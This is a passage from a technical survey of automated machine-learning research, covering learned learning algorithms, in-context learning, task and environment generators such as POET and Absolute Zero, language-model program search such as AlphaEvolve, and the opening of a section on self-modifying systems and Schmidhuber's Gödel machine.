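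Imitation by a network of the same size often improved performance on new tasks a little and required no further play. Searching for a formula rarely helped. Goldie and colleagues ran each search only once. They also used o3-mini, which is far weaker than the language models of 2026, so newer models may not share its trouble with many inputs.

### Learning without changing the weights

In 2016, two groups trained recurrent networks to do the learning themselves. Duan and colleagues called their method RL², and Wang and colleagues at DeepMind described a similar one in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Each episode has a new task, and the network's memory lasts for the whole episode. Along with each new observation, the network receives its previous action and the resulting reward. Between episodes, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward,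 which favours networks that use their first few actions to identify the task.

The simplest such task has two slot machines, or arms. One pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, and each episode begins with a random choice of which is which. The best strategy needs to remember only one number, $n$, which goes up by one whenever the left arm pays or the right arm doesn't, and down by one whenever the left arm doesn't pay or the right arm does. The probability that the left arm is the better one is $4^n/(4^n+1)$.

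| Pull | Arm | Result | $n$ | Probability that left is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Left | Pays | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Left | Nothing | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Right | Nothing | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | Left | Pays | 2 | 0.94 |

The network isn't given this formula, so training has to find weights that make some of its activations behave roughly like $n$. The researchers then freeze the weights, but the network still gets better at choosing during each episode. In the 2016 experiments, these networks did about as well as the best hand-designed strategies on the kinds of slot machines they had trained on.

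The learned strategy can fail on other kinds of machine. Suppose the arms swap after 50 pulls of a good left arm. By then $n$ is about 30, and each further pull on the left lowers it by 0.6 on average, so a network that had learned the rule perfectly would take about 50 more pulls to switch arms. Training on machines whose arms sometimes swap would produce a different strategy. In 2020, Oh and colleagues gave another limitation, that this kind of learning belongs to one particular network, as a reason for keeping the rule and the agent separate.

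MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine published in 2017, is in between. It uses ordinary gradient descent on each new task, but searches for starting weights $\theta$ from which one or a few steps are enough:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i^{test}\big(\theta - \eta \nabla L_i^{train}(\theta)\big)$$

In the animal photo example, these would be weights that training on a few pictures could turn into a classifier for any pair of animals. The weights change on each task according to a rule that people wrote.

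### In-context learning

A language model can also learn from its prompt. If the prompt pairs "red" with 3 and "table" with 5 and ends with "window", a capable model will usually answer 6, the number of letters. OpenAI drew attention to this ability, called in-context learning, with GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI had trained the model only to predict text. But text is full of passages, such as tables and lists, where the first entries help to predict the later ones, so a network that learns from earlier entries has a lower loss.

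The clearest evidence about the algorithm involved comes from small transformers that researchers train on number problems. Suppose that a prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and the network has to predict $y$ for a new input $x_q$. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, starting from a weight of zero, gives the prediction

$$\hat{y}_q = \eta \sum_i y_i \,(x_i x_q)$$

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and $\eta = 0.2$, the prediction is $0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 6$, which fits the doubling pattern. The same formula describes a simplified attention layer, which weights each earlier $y_i$ by how well its $x_i$ matches the new input. In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues showed that such a layer can perform the step exactly, and that training on such problems produces layers that do nearly the same thing. Garg and colleagues found that ordinary transformers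 trained on similar problems predict about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method.

Full language models are harder to interpret. Researchers at Anthropic identified induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. In small models, these heads appear at the same point in training that in-context learning suddenly improves. The evidence that the heads cause in-context learning is weaker for large models.

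When a model seems to learn from examples in its prompt, it is sometimes only recognizing a familiar task. In 2022, Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones, and accuracy on many classification tasks barely fell. The examples had mostly shown the models which task to do. The following year, Wei and colleagues at Google swapped the labels systematically, for instance marking good film reviews as negative. Large models often followed the swapped labels, while small ones mostly ignored them, so large models do take new information from the examples.

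### Is it discovery if nobody was searching?

The networks that learned to play slot machines are a fairly clear case of automated discovery. People chose tasks that reward learning, and the outer loop produced a way for the networks to learn. With language models, nobody tried to produce a learning algorithm or compared candidates. Pre-training still acted as an outer loop, because it kept changes to the weights that lowered the loss by making the model better at using its context.

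In-context learning therefore gives some support to Clune's claim about learned learning algorithms, even though pre-training itself is hand-designed. It is much less useful than DiscoRL for designing other systems, because nobody can yet extract the algorithm from a language model and use it to train a different network. What the model learns from a prompt is also lost once the prompt is gone, unless someone saves it.

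Hoppmann and Scholz warn that, without precise definitions and measures, it is hard to tell how much of what large models do is genuine meta-learning. A model that recognises a familiar task gives the same right answers as one that has just learned it, so researchers can't tell the two apart by ordinary accuracy scores.

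## Generating the tasks and data a system learns from

DeepMind's second learning rule, Disco103, did better on unfamiliar games than its first, and the researchers attributed most of the improvement to a wider range of training games. People had made all of those games, and someone would still have to supply the tasks even if the learning rule were perfect. An environment generator is a program that does this job by producing the worlds, problems or examples that another program learns from, usually adjusting them as the learner improves.

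In a fixed curriculum, people choose the tasks and their order beforehand. Self-play adapts to the learner, since the opponent improves along with the player, but the environment stays the same.

Clune called generating learning tasks the "likely hardest" of his three pillars. An outer loop can score an architecture or a learning rule by how well the trained model does its tasks, but a task generator needs a different measure because it makes the tasks itself. People could supply a final test and reward the generator for tasks that prepare the learner for it. Clune expects that to work for modest goals and fail for ambitious ones, because the steps that lead to an ambitious goal often look nothing like it. Microwave ovens came out of radar research, and rewarding engineers for heating food slightly faster would not have produced them. Without a final test, though, a generator could produce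 endless puzzles with no relevance to our world.

### POET's obstacle courses

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes the first system Clune's group built for this purpose. The system uses a simulated two-legged robot that walks from left to right through obstacle courses. A few numbers describe each course, such as the height of the stumps and the width of the gaps. Each course has its own agent, a small neural network that moves the robot's legs. The agent earns points for moving forward and loses 100 for falling, and it solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

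1. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained agent.
2. Once a course's agent scores 200, POET may copy the course and randomly alter some of its numbers.
3. It tests current agents on the copy and discards the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). It prefers courses that differ from earlier ones.
4. It trains each agent on its own course with evolution strategies.
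5. At intervals, it tries the agents on each other's courses. If a visiting agent does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

When the list of active courses is full, the oldest one leaves.

In one POET run, the agent on the flat course learned to shuffle along without standing up properly, which works on flat ground. At iteration 400, POET produced a copy of the course with small stumps, which nobody would have put in a curriculum for walking on flat ground. The copy's agent inherited the crouching walk and kept stumbling until, over several hundred iterations, it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET moved this agent back to the flat course to replace the one there. After further training, it scored 349. The original agent, given 3,000 iterations without transfers, reached only 309 and never stood up.

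When Wang and colleagues switched off transfers, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category. Training directly on a hard course also failed, because agents learned to stop in front of the first dangerous obstacle to avoid the penalty for falling. On three such courses, the best direct attempts scored between 14 and 40. With the same amount of computation, a curriculum that moved step by step from flat ground towards a chosen course solved many of the easier courses but not the hard ones.

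These comparisons favour POET somewhat, because the researchers chose the test courses from those it had already solved. It might have failed on courses that another method could handle. The comparisons do show that training on other courses first can work where direct training fails, but researchers can't aim POET at a particular course.

Step 5 comes from quality-diversity search, which looks for the best solution of each kind rather than the best overall. In Clune's example, a search over robot bodies keeps the fastest robot for each combination of height and weight. If changing a heavy robot produces a light one that is faster than the current light robot of the same height, the new robot replaces it. Clune and his colleagues used a collection of behaviours found this way to let a damaged robot find a new way of moving in one to two minutes. Ordinary quality-diversity search works within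 one environment, while POET applies the idea to a growing set of environments.

### Rewarding the gap between two learners

People had to choose POET's thresholds of 50 and 300 for this particular robot. A generator could instead try to make the agent fail, but then it soon learns to build mazes with no route to the goal. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, solved this problem by adding a second agent. In their method, PAIRED, the protagonist is the agent they want to train, and the antagonist is on the generator's side. For an environment $\theta$, the generator's reward is the regret:

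$$\text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi^P, \pi^A) = U^{\theta}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$$

Here $U^{\theta}$ is the total discounted reward that an agent collects, $\pi^A$ is the antagonist's behaviour and $\pi^P$ is the protagonist's. If the antagonist gets 0.8 in a maze and the protagonist gets 0.3, the generator earns 0.5. The generator earns nothing if the goal is walled off, because both agents get zero, or if both solve the maze equally well. Agents get more for reaching the goal quickly, so the generator gains most from the easiest maze that only the antagonist can solve, and it has to make harder mazes as the protagonist improves.

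Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible agent, for which the antagonist is only a substitute. If a maze has a solution but neither agent can find it, the generator gets no reward for that maze. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the generator and both agents reach an equilibrium, the protagonist's worst-case regret is as small as possible, but training may never reach an equilibrium.

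PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of attempts at Labyrinth and 18% at Maze, two test mazes designed by people. Agents trained against a purely hostile generator did so in 10% and 0%, and those trained on random layouts never succeeded at either.

Later methods often dropped the antagonist and estimated regret from the agent's own predictions of its reward. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that in a robot navigation task these estimates followed the agent's success rate rather than its regret, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. True regret worked well in settings simple enough to compute it. For other settings, the paper proposed scoring levels by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of attempts in which the agent succeeds. This score beat the established methods in four sets of environments.

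### Pictures that teach without looking like anything

A generator can also make training data. *Generative Teaching Networks* (Such, Rawal and colleagues, 2019) trains one network to produce examples for another. In the inner loop, the generator turns random numbers and a label, such as "7", into an image, and a new network trains on these images for a few steps. The outer loop tests that network on real labelled images and differentiates through the whole training process to improve the generator. Each round uses a new learner with a different structure and random weights, so the images can't be tailored to one network.

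The images didn't look like digits, but the learner trained on them could recognise real handwritten digits. Clune reported that it learned four times as fast as with real images, and Such and colleagues give a ninefold speed-up for their method. The order of the images also mattered, and the learner did better with a fixed sequence of 32 batches of 128 images than with an endless supply of new ones.

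The generator could have obtained all the information about digits in these images from the real ones in the outer loop. The method is best understood as compressing a dataset so that networks can learn from it in much less time, which helps when a search has to train thousands of them. Such and colleagues used it to shorten the training of each candidate in an architecture search by a factor of 300.

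### Language models that set the problems

POET could vary obstacles such as stumps and gaps, but it couldn't invent new kinds of object, such as a door. In 2024, Clune, Maxence Faldor, Jenny Zhang and Antoine Cully published OMNI-EPIC, in which a language model writes the code for each environment. The model reads descriptions of earlier tasks, including ones that agents failed, and proposes a new one. It then writes the simulated world, the reward and a test for success. In a separate call, a language model compares the new task with similar earlier ones and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different. An agent trains on the remaining tasks, and those it learns join the archive.

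The screening addresses a weakness of measuring novelty with a formula. A tower one centimetre taller is new, and climbing it may even take some practice, but a generator could go on making slightly taller towers forever. A language model has absorbed from human writing a rough idea of what people would find worth doing, so using one to screen tasks ties the generator to human taste. This is one answer to a question Clune left open in 2019, which was how to keep a generator to environments that people find interesting. In the longest run, which had 200 tasks, the researchers didn't train an agent and assumed that it would learn every task, so that run is evidence of variety but not of whether the tasks teach anything.

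In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single language model set problems and solve them. Each problem has a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and removes results above 10, so the input [3, 7, 4] gives [6, 8]. The model may have to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output ([3, 4] would also work here), or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Python runs the code to check that the problem is valid and to mark the answer.

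The same model sets problems and solves them. It receives a reward of 1 for each right answer and $1-\bar{r}$ for each problem it sets, where $\bar{r}$ is the share of its attempts at that problem that succeed. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, it receives no reward for setting the problem. Reinforcement learning then uses these rewards to improve the model in both roles.

Among models already specialised in coding, average scores rose by 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion. The best result was 1.8 points above earlier models that had trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. "Zero data" describes only this stage of training, because the models had already been pre-trained on an enormous amount of human text and code, without which they could hardly have written a valid program.

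### What should the generator be rewarded for?

All these methods favour tasks between trivial and impossible, but they differ in how hard the most rewarded tasks are. Absolute Zero gives the setter a larger reward the less often the solver succeeds, but no reward if every attempt fails, as usually happens with very hard problems. With $n$ attempts and a true success rate of $p$, the setter's average reward is $(1-p)-(1-p)^n$. The table uses $n = 8$.

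| Solver's true success rate | $p(1-p)$ | Absolute Zero's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The first score is highest at 50%, and the second at about 26%.

Neither measures learning. A program could scramble its input thoroughly and return 0 or 1. A solver that can't undo the scrambling will guess right half the time, which gives the problem the highest possible $p(1-p)$, but practice won't improve its guesses. Clune's proposal to reward learning progress would exclude this problem, but measuring progress requires training on a task before knowing whether the task is worth training on. The proposal also wouldn't exclude the ever taller towers. A generator therefore also needs some judgement of what is worth learning, and so far people have supplied it, directly or through a language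 model.

### Would it ever run out?

Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new and meaningful things. Novelty alone is too weak a test, because a program that counts upwards prints a new number every time. In 2024, Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a stricter definition with two conditions. An observer must find the products increasingly hard to predict from what came before, but must also get better at predicting them after seeing more of the history. The counting program fails the first condition and random noise fails the second. Whether a system meets the definition depends on the observer and on how long they watch, so a finite run can never prove that a system is open-ended.

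*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) measured whether a system was still producing new challenges by counting the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any of the agents so far, and that some agent eventually solved. For the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, because the few numbers that described a course allowed only a limited range of obstacles. The enhanced version drew its terrain with small evolving networks, which can describe any landscape. It also judged a course new if it changed the ranking of the agents, for example if a high-stepping robot beat the efficient walkers.

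With these changes, the count was still rising after 60,000 iterations, though slightly more slowly after the first 30,000. The researchers attribute the slowdown to harder courses needing more training. They expect the count to stop rising eventually, because a two-legged robot can cross only a limited range of terrain. Code can describe far more worlds than a list of stump heights can, but the language model writing the code may start repeating itself long before it exhausts the possibilities.

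### What the checker can't teach

Python can check an answer about a program, but not whether an essay is good or a drug works. Models trained this way can still improve at tasks outside their training. Zhao and colleagues found that mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points in two models with 7 billion weights, although the training contained only coding problems. Models that others had trained on human-chosen coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics.

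The improvement may come largely from using existing knowledge more reliably. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Absolute Zero, found that models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems beat their original versions when each had one attempt per problem, but solved fewer problems than the originals when each had hundreds. Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a mathematics model from the Qwen family at random, and its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 with correct rewards. Absolute Zero's main results also use Qwen models, so some of its gain might have appeared even with much worse problems.

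A checker can still take a learner beyond its starting knowledge. AlphaZero learned superhuman Go from the rules and the results of its own games. Researchers at Nvidia found that much longer reinforcement learning let a language model solve some kinds of puzzle that the original model never solved, however often it tried. In both cases, though, a program could check whether an answer was right. Facts about the world have to come from outside. SPICE, a 2025 system from researchers at Meta and their collaborators, lets the problem-setter read documents that the solver can't see, so its questions can contain information that is new to the solver.

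Without a reliable check, a model that trains on its own output can get worse. Suppose a program fits a bell curve to 100 numbers, draws 100 new numbers from that curve, fits another curve to those, and so on. The usual estimate of the variance is 1% too low on average, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original, and rare values disappear first. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported the same kind of decay, called model collapse, in a series of language models each trained on text from the one before (*Nature*, 2024).

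In those experiments, generated text replaced most or all of the human text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that the outcome is much better if each round's new data are added to the old. For a simple linear model, the error from noise after $n$ rounds is $n$ times that of the first round if new data replace the old, but at most about 1.64 times if the data accumulate.

R-Zero, a 2025 successor to Absolute Zero, shows how quickly errors can enter when nothing outside the model checks the answers. One copy of a model sets mathematics problems, and another answers each several times and treats its most common answer as correct. A model with 4 billion weights raised its average mathematics score by about six and a half points over three rounds, mostly in the first. Meanwhile, the problems became harder, and the share of these most common answers that were actually correct fell from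 79% to 63%.

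## Language models that write and improve machine-learning code

In language-model program search, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test runs and scores each new version, and good versions become starting points for further proposals. The test provides the outside check that R-Zero lacked. If the program is a loss function, an update rule or a training script, the language model is designing part of another learning system.

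Earlier program searches, such as AutoML-Zero, changed code at random. Most random edits to ordinary code cause a crash or do nothing useful, so these searches needed short programs and enormous numbers of attempts. A language model can rewrite a whole function and usually produces code that runs. Its training data also include research papers and open-source code, so it can propose methods that took people years to work out. The search could in principle reach any program that the programming language allows, but the model mostly proposes programs that resemble what people have already written.

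Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, applied this idea to mathematics by evolving a single short function. One problem was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid with three positions per dimension, without choosing any three in a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, up from the previous best of 496, but it needed millions of proposals. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), uses stronger models, edits whole files in any programming language, and typically needs only thousands of proposals.

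### One cycle, and a loss that improves

A person first describes the problem and supplies a starting program and an evaluator, the code that computes the score. AlphaEvolve then repeats six steps.

1. It selects a parent program from its database, favouring high scores.
2. It puts the parent's code into a prompt, along with the problem description.
3. A language model edits the code.
4. The system compiles and runs the new program.
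5. The evaluator scores it.
6. The system stores the program if it works and scores well enough.

Selection also has to preserve variety. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve can do this by evolving several separate populations or by keeping the best program of each kind.

Suppose the program is a loss function, used to train a model with a single weight that the model outputs for every example. The training labels are 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.3 and 7.0, and the 7.0 is a mistake. The validation labels average 2.1, so the evaluator scores each loss function by how far the trained weight is from 2.1.

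| Generation | Loss for an error $e$ | Trained weight | Distance from 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $e^2$ | 3.00 | 0.900 |
| 1 | $e^4$ | 3.92 | 1.822 |
| 1 | Size of $e$, ignoring its sign | 2.00 | 0.100 |
| 2 | Squared up to an error of 1, then a straight line | 2.25 | 0.150 |
| 3 | Squared up to an error of 0.5, then a straight line | 2.125 | 0.025 |

Squaring gives the wrong label far too much weight, and the fourth power gives it even more. The loss from generation 2 scores slightly worse than its parent, so a search that kept only its best program would drop it. If the search keeps it to preserve variety, generation 3 only has to change one number. A language model might propose this loss immediately, because statisticians have known it as the Huber loss since 1964.

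### A 23% faster kernel and a 1% shorter training run

AlphaEvolve has had a modest effect on AI development. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. This led to a 23% speedup in a kernel, a small program that does one heavily used calculation on a chip, and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The 23% is an average improvement over expert-designed rules, according to *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math*.

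The two figures differ because the kernel does only a small part of the work. If it takes a share $f$ of the training time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the total time falls by

$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

With $s = 1.23$, the kernel needs about 81% of its former time. If this reduced total training time by 1%, the kernel originally took up about 5.3% of that total. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, DeepMind's Alexander Novikov describes the 23% as an improvement in running time. If he means that the kernel's running time fell by 23%, its original share was about 4.3%. Either way, even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5% of the training time. A 1% saving would shorten a 90-day training run by about 22 hours.

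AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to Google's machines. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, and The Decoder reports that people can easily read it. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a program that computes attention in transformers, by up to 32.5%. That figure is a best case and doesn't measure how much sooner a training run would finish.

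Google made all these measurements on its own systems, and outsiders can't repeat them. Google Cloud, which now offers AlphaEvolve to customers, gives the same figures of 23%, 1% and 0.7%. The figures are believable because kernels are easy to time and the claimed savings are small. But a faster kernel does the same calculation in less time, so it doesn't change how well a model learns from a given amount of data.

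### Losses and rewards written by language models

An early success in the search for better learning methods was DiscoPOP, a loss for training language models on pairs of answers that people have compared. Let $x$ measure how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer, with $x = 0$ at the start. The standard hand-designed method, DPO, uses the loss $\log(1+e^{-x})$. In 2024, Chris Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to propose alternatives, trained a model with each, and gave GPT-4 the results. After about a hundred proposals, they chose

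$$L(x) = (1-s)\log(1+e^{-x}) + s\,e^{-x}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x/0.05}}$$

This loss matches DPO's when $x$ is clearly negative and is an exponential when $x$ is clearly positive. The researchers reported that it also worked on tasks the search hadn't used, including summarising. But the loss has a bump that a human designer would probably have smoothed out. It rises from about 0.79 at $x = -0.1$ to 0.85 at $x = 0$, where training starts, so its slope at first pushes the model slightly towards the worse answer.

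Eureka, published in 2023 by researchers at Nvidia and several universities, had GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots. The researchers reported that its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. Eureka did not change the learning algorithm, though, and a good reward may not help an agent whose algorithm or inputs are unsuitable.

*FARL* (Jin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model change the reward, the agent's inputs, the learning algorithm and its settings together. On a task where a simulated hand must move an object to a target, the resulting agent succeeded in 97.1% of attempts, compared with 1% for an agent trained with the design supplied with the task and 0% for Eureka's agent. Each agent trained for 5 million steps, but FARL's whole search used 408 million steps and Eureka's 110 million, so some of FARL's advantage may come from its larger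 search.

Some evidence also suggests that the wider search space helped. When Jin and colleagues allowed changes only to the inputs and reward, the search failed completely on a task that required finding a key and opening a door, while the full version always solved it. However, FARL designs a learning set-up for one task at a time, so these results don't show that it discovers generally useful methods.

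### Weak starting programs

A search can produce large percentage gains by starting from a poor program. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) evolved three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, changing parts such as the loss and the exploration method. When they started from their own version of one algorithm, SAC, the median gain over 17 tasks was 39.8%. On nine of those tasks, they also started from stronger open-source versions, and the median gain was 2.6%, compared with 20.1% from their own version.

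On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, evolution raised the score of the researchers' own program from 5,094 to 9,054. Before evolution, the open-source program scored 11,002 on HalfCheetah and beat the evolved version of the researchers' program on four of the nine tasks, so a large part of the headline gain came from fixing a weak implementation. Even the 2.6% figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same three training runs to pick the best of five finalists and to report its score.

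More encouragingly, in 16 of the 17 SAC tasks, the winning program had replaced the squared error in the part of the agent that predicts future reward with a loss, such as the Huber loss, that limits the influence of large errors. The researchers then tried four winning programs on other movement tasks. Three each improved the score on six or seven of eight new tasks. The fourth improved the score on only two, and its code contained fixed step counts that suited its original task.

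### Does evolution beat asking again?

Most of these systems have elaborate rules for choosing which programs to modify and for keeping the programs varied. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares one such system, the open-source ShinkaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. One asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, regardless of score.

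Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them, and the method that showed the model earlier programs matched or beat it on six. Both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten other optimisation problems, where each method could generate 50 programs per problem.

Information from people often mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square includes expert hints. With the hints, ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs, but with a plainer prompt it did so in only one. On another problem, all the methods lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

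The comparison is limited because Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem and couldn't test AlphaEvolve, which is closed. On one of the nine problems, fitting as many spheres as possible around a central one so that they all touch it in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve had found 593 and none of the cheaper searches found more than 438. DeepMind also reported worse results on two problems when it removed evolution from AlphaEvolve. Evolution may therefore help on hard problems with a large budget, while simple sampling is good enough for many smaller ones.

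Open successors have also matched some of AlphaEvolve's results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. With equal budgets, the system beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems.

### When the tasks are new

A discovered algorithm can overfit the tasks used to score it, just as a network can memorise its training photos. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) measured this for games with hidden information, such as poker. They used AlphaEvolve to improve counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR. A program using CFR plays against itself for many rounds and records its regret for each action, which is how much better that action would have done than the program's actual play. It then favours actions with high regret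 and outputs its average strategy over all rounds. The researchers judged strategies by exploitability, which is how much an ideal opponent could gain against them.

The search used four small games. The best algorithm it found, VAD-CFR, was then compared with seven older algorithms on those four games and 14 new ones, and it was less exploitable than all seven on 15 of the 18. But some of its parts helped mainly on the original four. Removing the part that tracks how much regrets fluctuate typically made exploitability about seven times higher on the original games but only about 7% higher on the new ones.

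The researchers removed several such parts by hand. The simpler version, WOP-CFR, was typically about 24% less exploitable on the new games than VAD-CFR, although it did worse on the original four. Many of the new games were larger versions of the original ones, so this is only a partial test of generality. The results also come from a single AlphaEvolve run.

*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiscoGen, a program that tests a wider range of algorithms. It can generate about 99 billion tasks, such as designing a loss function for image classification. An agent develops its algorithm on some datasets, and DiscoGen then tests the algorithm on others that the agent never sees.

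Goldie and colleagues tested three open-weight language models on a fixed set of these tasks and compared the models' algorithms with standard ones using Elo ratings, which convert wins and losses into scores on a single scale.

| | Rating on the agent's datasets | Rating on hidden datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithms | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1031 | 998 |
| Devstral2 | 948 | 928 |
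| GPT-OSS 120B | 892 | 931 |

By these ratings, the standard algorithm would beat DeepSeek-V3.2's about 64% of the time on the datasets the agent had used and 70% on hidden ones. The agents could have written the standard algorithms themselves, but they often didn't produce working code. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced working code in 66% of attempts, and in only 41% when it had to design every replaceable part.

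These results are poor, but the models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and each agent could take only a limited number of actions rather than run thousands of trials. Better instructions also helped. The agent did better on hidden datasets when another language model rewrote its prompt after each of 30 different tasks than when the prompt was revised 30 times on a single task.

### What a fast score leaves out

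Kernels are ideal for this kind of search because a program can quickly check their output and measure their speed. Choosing an evaluator for other problems is often much harder. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users of AlphaEvolve spent months working out constraints and scores that would guide it to valid solutions.

For learning algorithms, the problem is the computing time each score takes. Li, Ge and colleagues estimate that fully testing 230 programs for RLDiscover would take about 1,330 GPU-hours per search. They cut this to about 87 by running every program briefly and only the promising ones for longer. In FARL's key-and-door task, however, early scores were misleading. One design reached 79.9% success after 75,000 steps but fell to 5.2% by 300,000. Another began at 8.0% and reached 99.5% after 150,000.

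### Is it a discovery?

Language models are trained on published research, so an algorithm that looks new may be a combination of existing ideas. One response is to ban familiar ideas. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) banned several standard mechanisms, including bootstrapping. They scored each candidate with 25 training runs, and each generation took about 30 hours on four graphics processors. They report that, after further tuning, the best algorithms were competitive with standard ones. This shows that a language model can design a working algorithm without some of the usual parts, though the algorithm may still draw on less familiar ideas from the literature.

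A fair test of novelty would check whether the algorithm has a part that earlier methods lacked, whether that part helps on new tasks, and whether tuning an older method would work just as well. WOP-CFR is a good algorithm to test this way because its formulas are short.

| Part of WOP-CFR | Earlier version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average strategy | CFR+ (2014) has a setting that delays averaging | The length of the delay |
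| Shrinks old negative regrets every round | DCFR (2019) multiplies them by 0.5 at its recommended setting | The multiplier is about 0.35 at round 500 |
| Uses the latest regret to predict the next one | PCFR+ (2021) does this | The prediction counts for less over time |
| Raises regrets to the power 1.5 | Earlier regret-based methods also used powers | The choice of power |

The delay is useful, since removing it from VAD-CFR typically made exploitability about 100 times higher on the new games. Li, Schultz and colleagues call it the most critical feature that the language model discovered, but the search started from CFR+, whose inventor had already described such a delay. The researchers also say the multiplier for negative regrets decays rapidly towards zero, but by their formula it is still 0.33 at round 1,000.

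WOP-CFR therefore does poorly on the first question. The closest thing to a new part is the fading prediction, which modifies a known one. On the second, the parts it keeps clearly help on new games. Answering the third would require comparing it with DCFR and PCFR+ after giving each the same delay and a similar amount of tuning. Without that comparison, the best description of WOP-CFR is a useful new combination with well-chosen numbers. Many algorithms published by people fit the same description, including DCFR, which mainly changed how CFR weights earlier rounds.

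## Programs and models that modify themselves

AlphaEvolve was the same program after it produced WOP-CFR as before, and no better at designing the next algorithm. Recursive self-improvement requires more. A system has to meet three conditions:

1. It changes some part of itself.
2. The next round inherits the change, so work continues from the changed system.
3. The changed system is better at making the next change.

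Condition 3 is hard to test, because even a better improver makes smaller gains once the easy changes are gone. Suppose an agent solves 20% of some tasks and rewrites itself to reach 26%. Much later, at 50%, it rewrites itself and reaches only 53%. The gain has halved, but the later version may still be the better improver. To find out, we can give both versions the same starting program $p$ and the same number of attempts. If $G(s, p)$ is the average gain that version $s$ achieves on $p$, condition 3 requires

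$$G(s_{k+1}, p) > G(s_k, p)$$

If the later version could take the original agent from 20% to 32%, it would pass.

Using more computation to answer a question isn't self-modification. A model that answers a question 50 times and picks the most common answer may do better, but it starts the next question unchanged. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, draws the same distinction. Improving another program isn't self-modification either. AlphaEvolve is harder to classify because it slightly sped up the training of the Gemini models it runs on. But people chose that problem and trained the next Gemini, and faster training doesn't by itself make AlphaEvolve's next proposal better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise separates AI that assists research from research that can sustain its own improvement, and puts AlphaEvolve in the first group.

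### The Gödel machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a self-improving machine in *Gödel Machines*. It may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for solving its tasks. It also has a utility function, which defines its goal, and a set of axioms. According to *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber's short history of AI, the axioms describe the hardware, the original software and whatever people know about the environment. A proof searcher then goes through pairs of proofs and programs until it proves that

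$$E[\text{utility if the new program runs now}] > E[\text{utility if the search continues}]$$

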